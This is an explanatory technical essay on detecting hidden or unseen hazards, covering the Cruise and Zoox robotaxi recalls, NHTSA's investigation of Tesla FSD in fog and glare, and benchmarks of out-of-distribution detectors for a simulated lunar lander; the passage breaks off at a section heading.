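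Tracking software usually compares each new set of detections with the objects it already knows, and deletes an object that has gone unmatched for long enough. It could instead keep the object and calculate where it might be, by taking the area the object could have reached since the last sighting and removing every part that sensor data shows is empty. In this case the pedestrian was at most about 8 feet from the bumper when last classified correctly. If nobody is visible on the road around the car, the pedestrian could only be close against it or underneath it.

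For example, suppose the software initially gives a 10% probability that the person is in the hidden area and 90% that the person is in view. Suppose also that it would detect a person in view 95% of the time. If it detects nobody, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hidden area to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

The robot in the row of squares reasoned in the same way when it did not see the goal.

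This method needs an earlier sighting, so it cannot detect someone who crawled under a parked robotaxi while its sensors were off. It also needs a way to clear old objects, or the robotaxi would keep tracking people who had long since walked away. Most of these people would not keep the robotaxi from moving, because it has to wait only when the hidden area includes the space that its wheels or body are about to pass through. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van across the street, the hidden area is far from the wheels.

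### Stopping after unexplained contact

A simpler remedy is for the car to stay still after any contact its software cannot explain, until a person has checked. Staying still is usually acceptable whether the pedestrian is beside the car or under it, so the car does not need to locate the pedestrian. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

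In the numerical example from the first section, stopping was worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeded 0.5%. After an impact with something other than a vehicle, the chance that a person is touching the car is probably far higher. Stops after these impacts would also be infrequent. Of the 2,759 reports Cruise gave the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists only 34 under crashes or fires.

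Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could have checked. By Koopman's timeline, they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already begun to pull over. If the car had waited a few seconds, they would have had a chance to intervene. It is less certain that they would have recognized the danger. In interview notes, one operator described seeing the pedestrian land on the hood and being able to "see and hear the bumps", but Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening.

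A stopped car may block traffic or emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. Engineers call the goal of such a maneuver a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level possible. He proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who might be underneath. To meet that standard, a car without a sensor covering its underside would need to remember where people were or have a human check.

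### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the car could pull over when it should stay still after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that with the new software the car would have stayed still on October 2. It did not explain how the software makes that decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update added memory, a stricter rule for stopping or better detection near the car.

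Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well. Safety engineers use this term for cases where a system works as specified but the specification is inadequate for the situation. Checks for broken parts will not find such problems.

Experience on the road was unlikely to reveal the problem either. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the old software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of driving five million miles without one is about 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower. Cruise made this estimate by reviewing old driving data and running simulations for three weeks after the accident.

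By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business and none of its software was running on public roads. The agency had counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. Five collisions are too few to teach a system the many ways a person can end up against a car.

### Whether the car could have avoided the impact

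Cruise said in a public statement in January 2024 that its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian, but accepted that the car had misclassified the collision. Exponent's position was similar but more cautious. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided all contact if it had begun to brake by then. Human drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

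Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. It had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. It had also recorded the Nissan's collision and kept driving.

Exponent's own figures support Koopman on the second point. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so the robotaxi had 2.1 seconds to start braking and avoid all contact. A person may need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but on Koopman's timeline, the robotaxi's software began to brake 0.16 seconds after it predicted its own collision. To react in time, it would have needed a rule that treats a collision in the next lane as a danger to the car itself.

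Cruise employees did not think such a rule was reasonable. Luu's notes quote staff who called questions of this kind "insane hypotheticals" after a meeting with the Department of Motor Vehicles. But similar chains of events have happened since. In July 2026 a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo robotaxi, according to a crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026). The next month a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account describes a robotaxi driving off with someone underneath it.

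### A fallen rider beside a Zoox robotaxi

An incident closer to the second half of the Cruise accident happened in San Francisco on May 8, 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi operated by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and fell right next to it. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries from the initial collision.

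Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph) might fail to detect a person lying in certain places right beside it, lose track of them, and drive off. Zoox considered this very unlikely at higher speeds, and added that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But an alert alone does not keep a car still, and on May 8 the car moved after an impact. Impact detection also cannot help when someone falls beside the car without touching it.

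The new software combines the two remedies from the Cruise case. Heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes a company statement that the update improves tracking and further prevents the car from moving when a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user is close by. Since Zoox changed only the software, the improvement must come from signals the sensors already delivered, from memory of earlier sightings, or from more cautious rules. Neither Zoox nor Cruise stated in its recall report how close to the car, or how far under it, the sensors can detect a person.

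## Tesla's system for detecting degraded camera visibility

Fog, dust or a low sun can quickly shorten, within seconds, the distance at which a car's sensors can detect a person or another vehicle. A driving system that misses the change may keep going at a speed that only suits a clear road. Tesla's cars have software meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. The company developed it in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

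Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera visibility supports Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat supervises. NHTSA is investigating whether the software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time.

### The investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. On March 18, 2026, it closed that evaluation and began an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person who died was a pedestrian.

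In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update might have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

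The number of crashes is uncertain too. According to NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis, Tesla said that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. It is also hard to judge risk from nine crashes without knowing the distance driven in fog and glare, or how often human drivers crash on the same roads.

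NHTSA has described concerns and an "alleged defect", which does not establish that a defect exists. The trucking magazine Land Line explains that the agency upgrades an investigation when it has enough information to suggest that a problem may be real and significant. Just Auto notes that NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall.

Most of Tesla's side of the case is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential forever, arguing that they would help competitors improve their vehicles and that others could use them to damage its brand. Tesla made a similar request in March 2026 for data on eight incidents. One follow-up answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

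NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions on July 2, 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Together, the questions describe fairly completely what a visibility detector should do and how its maker should test it. Answers were originally due August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions. When NHTSA granted the extension on August 6, the investigation had not led to a defect finding or a recall.

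### Why fog can look like an empty road

Object-detection software normally outputs a list of the objects it finds in an image. If the list is empty, the road may be clear, or the camera may be unable to see what is on it. A safe driving system therefore needs a third category, besides "occupied" and "empty", for parts of the road it cannot see.

Fog scatters light from an object away from the camera, and also scatters daylight toward the camera. A standard model gives the brightness of a pixel as

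brightness = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in meters, β measures how thick the fog is, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β.

Suppose visibility is 100 meters, so β is 0.03. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, let the fog be 200 and a dark car be 20.

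| Distance to the car | Share of its light that arrives | Its brightness in the image | Difference from the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30% | 146 | 54 |
| 80 m | 9% | 184 | 16 |
| 150 m | 1.1% | 198 | 2 |
| 300 m | 0.01% | 199.98 | 0.02 |

The total variation distance from the first section limits how well any software can detect the car. Suppose that each pixel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and that the car covers 200 pixels at 150 meters and 50 pixels at 300 meters. If the software is given the fog's exact brightness and where to look, the total variation distance between images with and without the car is nearly 1 at 150 meters but only about 0.03 at 300 meters. An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore detect at most 4% of cars at 300 meters.

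Better training could therefore help a great deal at 80 meters, where a network trained mostly on clear images might miss a car that is still clearly visible in the data, but it cannot help at 300 meters. Real fog is also uneven, which reduces the best performance that training can achieve at every distance.

Glare can hide an object from a camera. Each point on the sensor has a maximum value, and if sunlight pushes a whole patch to that maximum, a white truck in that patch looks identical to an empty stretch of road. Sunlight can also scatter in the lens or on a dirty windshield, which brightens the whole image and reduces contrast, much as fog does.

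According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation in camera visibility caused by glare. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that can use it.

If the name means that the software reads the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture, that could help in some cases. A sensor might record values up to 4,095, which the camera then compresses to a range of 0 to 255. Raw values of 3,600 and 3,900 could both become 255 in the picture, but software that reads the raw data could still tell them apart. If two parts of the scene are both too bright for the sensor, however, it records 4,095 for each, and the software can't distinguish them. Raw data also can't restore light that fog or dust scattered before it reached the lens, and the nine crashes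 involved those conditions as well as glare.

### Estimating how far the cameras can see

The fog leaves almost no trace of the car at 300 meters in the image, but a detector can measure the fog from its effect on things that are still visible, such as lane markings. If the road is roughly flat, the detector can use the camera's height and angle to calculate how far away the markings are.

For example, suppose a marking 30 meters ahead has only 55% of the contrast of an identical marking 10 meters ahead. Light from the farther marking passes through 20 more meters of fog, so e^(−20β) = 0.55. That gives a β of about 0.03 and a visibility of about 100 meters. The detector can use this estimate to determine that a car 300 meters ahead would be invisible, but not whether one is there.

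This estimate can be too low or too high. If the air is clear but the farther marking is worn and has 80% of the contrast of the nearer one, the calculation gives a visibility of only 270 meters. Averaging over many markings reduces that error. Overestimating visibility is more dangerous. If a fog bank begins 60 meters ahead, the markings at 10 and 30 meters still look clear, so the detector must also check whether the road's texture disappears sooner than it should. On a snow-covered road with no visible texture, the detector has little to measure and should report that visibility is unknown.

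Mud on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so software can distinguish it from fog using a few seconds of video. A neighboring camera with an overlapping view can confirm this. Glare is partly predictable because software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location, then predict whether the next bend will turn the cameras toward the sun.

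Another approach is to monitor the confidence scores that the object-detection software attaches to its results. NHTSA asked Tesla whether its system uses such scores, the status of the sensors or something else. A falling score can be a useful warning when a vehicle ahead is fading into fog, but the software produces no score for a vehicle it never detected. A high score doesn't prove that the view is good either, since some driving models answer questions about a scene without receiving the images.

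### Training and testing

To train a detector, engineers need images with known visibility, which they can make by applying the fog equation to clear images in which they know the distance to every pixel. One photograph can yield versions with visibilities of 50, 100 and 300 meters, each with an exact label. The simple equation describes uniform fog in daylight and leaves out the halos around headlights at night. A network may also learn to recognize the artificial effect instead of real fog, so its makers need to test it in real fog while an instrument measures the actual visibility.

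People can label a blocked lens by outlining the mud, ice or water drops in real images. A thin film of dirt is harder to label, because whether it matters depends on the scene behind it.

Engineers can also use a moving car's later images to label its earlier ones. At 70 mph, the car covers 94 meters in three seconds. If its cameras first detect a stopped vehicle at 60 meters, that vehicle was 154 meters away three seconds earlier. Engineers can label the earlier image as one in which a vehicle at 154 meters was not detectable. This works only when there is an object to detect, so an empty foggy road yields no such label.

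NHTSA asked how large the training, validation and test sets were for two versions of Tesla's detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. The number of these examples matters more than the size of the sets, because a test set of a million images may contain only 100 independent encounters with dust. A detector that caught all 100 could still miss about 3% of dust encounters in general. Hundreds of frames from one drive through the same dust cloud do not count as hundreds of independent encounters.

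The agency also asked for the detector's alarm threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences. All four counts are necessary because poor visibility is rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously low in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but reduce the correct ones to 80. Drivers would trust the alarm more, but it would miss 20 dangerous minutes instead of five.

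Tesla may have faced this choice, but it has not published figures that would show how it decided. NHTSA asked what the company had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking that follows them, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen may miss a real one.

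### From obscured view to braking

In its seventh question, NHTSA divides conditions of poor visibility into those in which the system keeps driving, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognize. Tesla cannot answer the last part from the detector's output alone, so it needs crash records, tests in fog of measured density, or data from another kind of sensor.

For the conditions the system does recognize, NHTSA asked how long each step takes, from when an obstruction comes into view to recognition, alert and disengagement. The table shows why these delays matter, using illustrative times that are not Tesla's figures. The car is traveling at 70 mph (31.3 meters per second) and brakes at 7 meters per second squared.

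| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognizes that visibility is poor | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| It decides to alert the driver | 0.5 s | 16 m |
| The driver understands the alert and starts to brake | 2.5 s | 78 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | 4.5 s | 70 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 195 m |

A car that starts this sequence at the edge of a fog bank will hit a vehicle stopped 150 meters inside it. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car is 31 meters away, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react will not brake before the crash.

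If the car brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, while the driver is reacting to the alert, the total falls from 195 to 156 meters. Slowing is a sensible fallback because it helps whether or not there is something in the fog, although hard braking could cause a rear-end collision.

Matching speed to visibility at all times would be safer still. With a visibility of 100 meters and the four-second delay in the table, a car must drive no faster than about 42 mph to be able to stop within that distance. If the car braked by itself one second after an obstacle came into view, the limit would be almost 70 mph. But this assumes that the software detects a vehicle as soon as it comes within 100 meters, where only 5% of the vehicle's light gets through.

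A handover also depends on the driver's attention. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In an earlier analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, NHTSA counted 211 crashes in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency also discussed what happens when an inattentive driver meets a situation the system cannot detect.

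A driver who believes FSD works in all conditions has less reason to take over when a yellow message appears. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a video post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

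Rules about broken equipment may not cover this kind of failure. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking requirement from 2029 to 2031. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency also wants these systems to detect malfunctions and warn of them. A camera in thick fog is not malfunctioning, since it correctly records the fog.

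### What radar and lidar add

Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimeter across, much larger than the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter light strongly. Automotive radar uses waves about four millimeters long, which pass through fog with little loss. Radar also emits its own signal, so the sun does not blind it. It cannot read lane markings or traffic lights, but it can detect a vehicle ahead, which FSD failed to do in some of the crashes.

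Lidar also supplies its own light and measures distance directly, which helps in glare. But its wavelengths are usually only a little longer than visible light, so fog and dust scatter its light too. The light that fog reflects back to the lidar is evidence of poor visibility.

Tesla removed the front radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), which is openly critical of the company, quotes private messages in which Musk explained the decision to the article's author. Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that combining cameras with ordinary radar would be less safe than using cameras alone, because "radar actually reduces signal/noise". The author replied that high-definition radars were already available,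 and says Musk did not respond to that point.

Musk's objection has a real basis. If a radar can separate directions only to within two degrees, its uncertainty at 150 meters is more than five meters, wider than a traffic lane. The radar may then confuse a sign beside the road with a stopped car, so a car that brakes at every such echo will often brake unnecessarily.

Still, a second sensor cannot lower the best achievable detection rate, because software can always ignore it. Radar can make a car less safe only if the software combines the two sensors badly. Combining them well requires an estimate of how far the cameras can see.

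Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stopped vehicle is 120 meters ahead. The radar returns an echo from 90% of such vehicles, and a misleading echo 5% of the time when there is none. After an echo, the chance of a vehicle is about 15%. Now suppose that the cameras report nothing. In clear air they might miss only 2% of vehicles at that distance, so the chance falls to about 0.4%, below the 0.5% at which stopping was worthwhile in the first section's example. In fog they might miss 95%, and the chance stays near 15%. (The calculation assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent and that the cameras never report a vehicle that isn't there.)

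The software should therefore respond firmly in fog to a radar echo that it would mostly ignore on a clear day. If it gave radar a fixed weight, it would brake too often on clear days or too rarely in fog. The software could also use radar to check the visibility detector. If radar repeatedly finds vehicles at 120 meters that the cameras miss, the cameras' range is probably shorter than 120 meters, even if the detector estimated a longer range.

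Tesla may already have studied this question. It gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for the test records and messages behind it. Guessing from the title, Electrek considers it almost certain that the document contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss. NHTSA wrote only that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone.

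## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in a simulated lunar lander

Engineers can build a detector for fog because they know cars will meet fog. For conditions nobody has thought of, they can train an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on records of the agent's normal operation. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested how well this works for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft.

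Researchers developed many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for single images, but an agent's data come in sequences that its actions help produce. A reading can be normal by itself but impossible given the engine the agent just fired.

### The lander and the detectors

LunarLander is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent observes eight numbers: the lander's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The agent can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing.

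Mittag and colleagues trained a neural network for 210,000 steps, until it landed well, and then froze it. They recorded 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps and used them to train eight detectors. For each of nine faults, they then produced 20 runs in which the fault began at step 166.

The researchers added five of the faults by altering the recorded readings after normal flights, so the agent never had to respond to them. The other four acted during the flight and could send the lander off course.

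One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a reading x is from the average normal reading μ, allowing for how the variables usually vary together:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. For example, if two variables each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the score is about 4 when both equal 2, but 80 when one equals 2 and the other −2. The individual values are equally common, but the second combination almost never occurs.

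Another detector trains M networks on different random samples of the normal data. Each network predicts the next reading from the current reading and action, and the score is the variance of their predictions ŝ around the mean prediction s̄:

score = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ(t+1) − s̄(t+1)‖²

This is *ensemble disagreement*. The networks should agree in situations that were common in training and differ in unfamiliar ones.

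The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, also trains several networks but compares their predictions with what happened. Each network gives a probability distribution for the next reading. The detector draws several samples from each distribution, and its score is the squared error of the closest one:

score = min over all samples of ‖s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)‖²

The PEDM score is based on a residual, as in the mass balance at Texas City, but the expected value comes from a learned model instead of the tower's dimensions. The score can differ greatly from ensemble disagreement. If three networks predict speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the lander then reports 2.0, their disagreement is only 0.007, because the disagreement formula leaves out the actual reading. With one sample at each predicted speed, the PEDM score is (2.0 − 1.1)² = 0.81.

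Of the other five detectors, one estimates how densely normal readings cluster around a new reading. Another compresses each reading, reconstructs it, and measures the error. A third computes statistics such as averages and slopes over a window of recent steps. The cumulative-sum detector adds up small deviations over time, and the Lyapunov detector measures how fast the lander's path separates from the most similar normal path.

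### Results by fault

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and the delay before its alarm. Mittag and colleagues assigned runs without an alarm a delay of 334 steps, the time from the start of the fault to the end of the run.

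| Fault | Effect | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random errors to all readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Broken correlations | Shuffles some variables' values in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Dropout | Sets random readings to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Regime switch | Shifts all readings and spreads them out | Density | 0.997 | 0 |
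| Scaled movement | Multiplies every change in the lander's state | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Stuck engine control | Repeats one engine action | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Gradual drift | Scales movement more and more over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delay | Replaces readings with ones from up to 10 steps earlier | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Fault tied to one action | Scales movement only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

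The four faults that are easiest to detect alter the readings directly, producing values or patterns that rarely occur in normal flight. A stuck engine control also shows up in single readings, because it soon pushes the lander into unusual states. Faults that leave each reading plausible are harder to detect, because a detector has to consider how readings and actions relate to each other.

Delay is the clearest example. Every delayed reading is genuine, and so is the change from one to the next. The only evidence of the delay is that the change resulted from an action several steps ago and may not fit the current one. If the two actions are the same, the transition looks normal. If they differ in 40% of steps, a detector that catches all of those but performs at chance on the rest has an AUROC of only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

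The lag between an engine firing and the lander's response stays the same throughout the run, so a better detector could estimate it from a longer history that includes many firings. The low AUROC may therefore be due to the detectors rather than a lack of evidence. But while the lander is at rest, a delayed reading is identical to a current one, so no detector can tell them apart.

The scoring method may explain part of the low result for the fault tied to the main engine. It counts every step after 166 as abnormal, even when the main engine is off and the fault has no direct effect. If the engine fired in 30% of steps and all the others looked normal, a detector that caught every affected step would score 0.65.

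None of the nine faults is completely hidden. Suppose instead that the lander had limited fuel and no gauge, and started with a half-full tank. If the fuel's weight were negligible, the readings would be the same as with a full tank until the engine failed. The total variation distance would be zero until then, so every detector would have an AUROC of 0.5, however many normal runs it had trained on.

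Unusual data do not always indicate danger. Mittag and colleagues did not report how often the lander crashed, and five of the faults were added after the flight, so they did not affect how it flew. Weak faults are also harder to detect than strong ones. For scaled movement, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when each change was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 at 1.15 times.

### Alarms that sound too late

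PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but it took 272 steps on average to sound an alarm and never sounded one for the fault tied to the main engine. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in normal data set aside for calibration, so a single odd but harmless transition could make the threshold very high. Faulty steps often scored above normal steps at the same point in a run but still below the threshold.

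Lowering PEDM's threshold enough to catch 95% of the steps with delayed readings would also cause false alarms at about 85% of normal steps.

A quick alarm can also be a coincidence, because even a detector that sounds at random will eventually sound after a fault begins. In the runs with the fault tied to the main engine, the cumulative-sum detector sounded first, after 146 steps on average. But its AUROC for that fault was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so the fault probably did not cause those alarms.

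### A detector that mostly measured time

The Lyapunov detector's scores rise even during normal runs, so comparing its scores before and after a fault begins in the same run can overstate how well it detects the fault. By this method it had an average AUROC of 0.901, apparently one of the best results. When Mittag and colleagues took runs without any fault and treated step 166 as the start of one, it still had an AUROC of 0.812.

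A detector that outputs only the step number would do even better on this test. Its score is always higher after step 166 than before, so its AUROC is 1.

The researchers therefore compared each score after the fault began with the score at the same step of a normal run that started from the same random seed. A clock has an AUROC of 0.5 under this comparison. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. The table uses the corrected AUROCs.

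### Fewer statistics and a reversed model

Designers disagree about how complex a detector needs to be. An earlier one called DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each variable over a short window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, used only two. Over a window of ten readings, their detector calculates the mean and the similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it:

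similarity = c × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences, and c and σ are adjustable constants. The mean responds to lasting shifts, and the similarity responds to changes in the short-term pattern. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

In tests on a balancing pole and a simulated robot arm with time-correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 cases. PEDM was much better at detecting four of five severe disturbances to the arm's actions or physics, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 against DEEDEE's 0.65 to 0.72. Statistics of the readings can be enough to detect a fault that changes their level or pattern, but a model of what each action does can reveal other faults.

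These tests counted steps before the fault as normal and later steps as abnormal, so time may have affected the scores. On a second robot arm, DEEDEE scored 0.84 or 0.85 in eight of ten cases, with little difference between minor and severe faults. Scores that depended largely on time would show this pattern. Applying the same scoring to runs without a fault would show whether time had this effect.

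Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve on prediction error with an idea from physics. A large error may mean that something is wrong, or just that this part of the flight is always hard to predict. They trained one model to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, and another to work backward from s′ to s. Their detector uses the difference

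log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a),

where q is the probability density that each model assigns. They hoped that any difficulty common to both directions would cancel out. The detector compares this difference with its normal value at the same step and averages the result over 20 steps.

The detector had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors across six simulated tasks, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. But when the researchers removed only the backward model, the AUROC did not change significantly, and alarms sounded about two steps earlier. Averaging over 20 steps contributed more to the improvement, adding 0.040 in a test at medium severity. The researchers concluded that the backward model had no demonstrated benefit and recommended the version without it.

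The figure of 0.958 covers only noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck controls, because the researchers could not reliably adjust the severity of the other faults in all six tasks. On the lander's delay fault, three detectors that evaluate one reading at a time scored between 0.50 and 0.51. The new detector scored about 0.68, but only 0.517 without action data. Action data added just 0.010 on the four easier faults but was essential for detecting delay.

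PEDM's speed is less impressive when compared with that of a random alarm. Nearly all the detectors sounded at about 5% of normal steps, or 25 times in a 500-step run. A random alarm with that rate would first sound about 20 steps after a fault began, while PEDM took 12.5 steps on the four easier faults.

### The case against classifier-based detectors

Many out-of-distribution detectors for images reuse a network trained to sort images into known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is fundamentally mistaken. Some of these detectors measure how uncertain the network is about an image's class, and others measure how far the network's features for the image are from its features for the training images. Neither quantity is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

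A network that has learned only to separate cats from dogs can still classify an airplane with high confidence. The airplane looks like neither animal, but it may have some feature that the network uses to tell them apart. Suppose that pointed outlines count toward "cat", and that the probability of a cat is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total score for "cat". An airplane with a score of 5 then gets a 99.3% probability of being a cat. The probability is this high because the network has only two possible answers and the evidence strongly favors one of them.

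A familiar image can also be ambiguous. A photograph of several objects may have several correct labels, so the network is uncertain even if it trained on many such photographs. In tests by Li and colleagues, uncertainty-based detectors separated images of this kind from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Internal features have a different problem, because a network can discard evidence that is clear in the pixels when it compresses an image. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance between features gave an AUROC of 0.537.

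To estimate the best possible result, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have examples of the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a difficult set of images. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features.

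According to Li and colleagues, ensembles do not solve the problem. As normal training data grows, uncertainty about the networks' parameters shrinks and their predictions differ less, but unfamiliar objects can still appear. In one of the group's experiments, using this uncertainty helped less as the training set grew.

A density model does not use classes. It estimates p(x), how common an image or reading x is in normal data, and raises an alarm when p(x) is low. But the best detector would use the ratio p(x | abnormal)/p(x), which also depends on how common x is among abnormal cases.

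Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data from a bell curve centered on 0 and abnormal data from one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although −2 is almost certainly normal, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A detector that gives higher values higher anomaly scores has an AUROC of 0.921. But if the abnormal data were centered on −2, that detector's AUROC would be only 0.079, so choosing it requires some knowledge of the abnormal cases.

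The argument applies only partly to the lander. None of its detectors uses a classifier, and PEDM compares its predictions with actual readings. But the Mahalanobis and density detectors depend on how common a reading is in normal flight, and ensemble disagreement can miss a fault when the networks make the same wrong prediction.

### When detection is learnable

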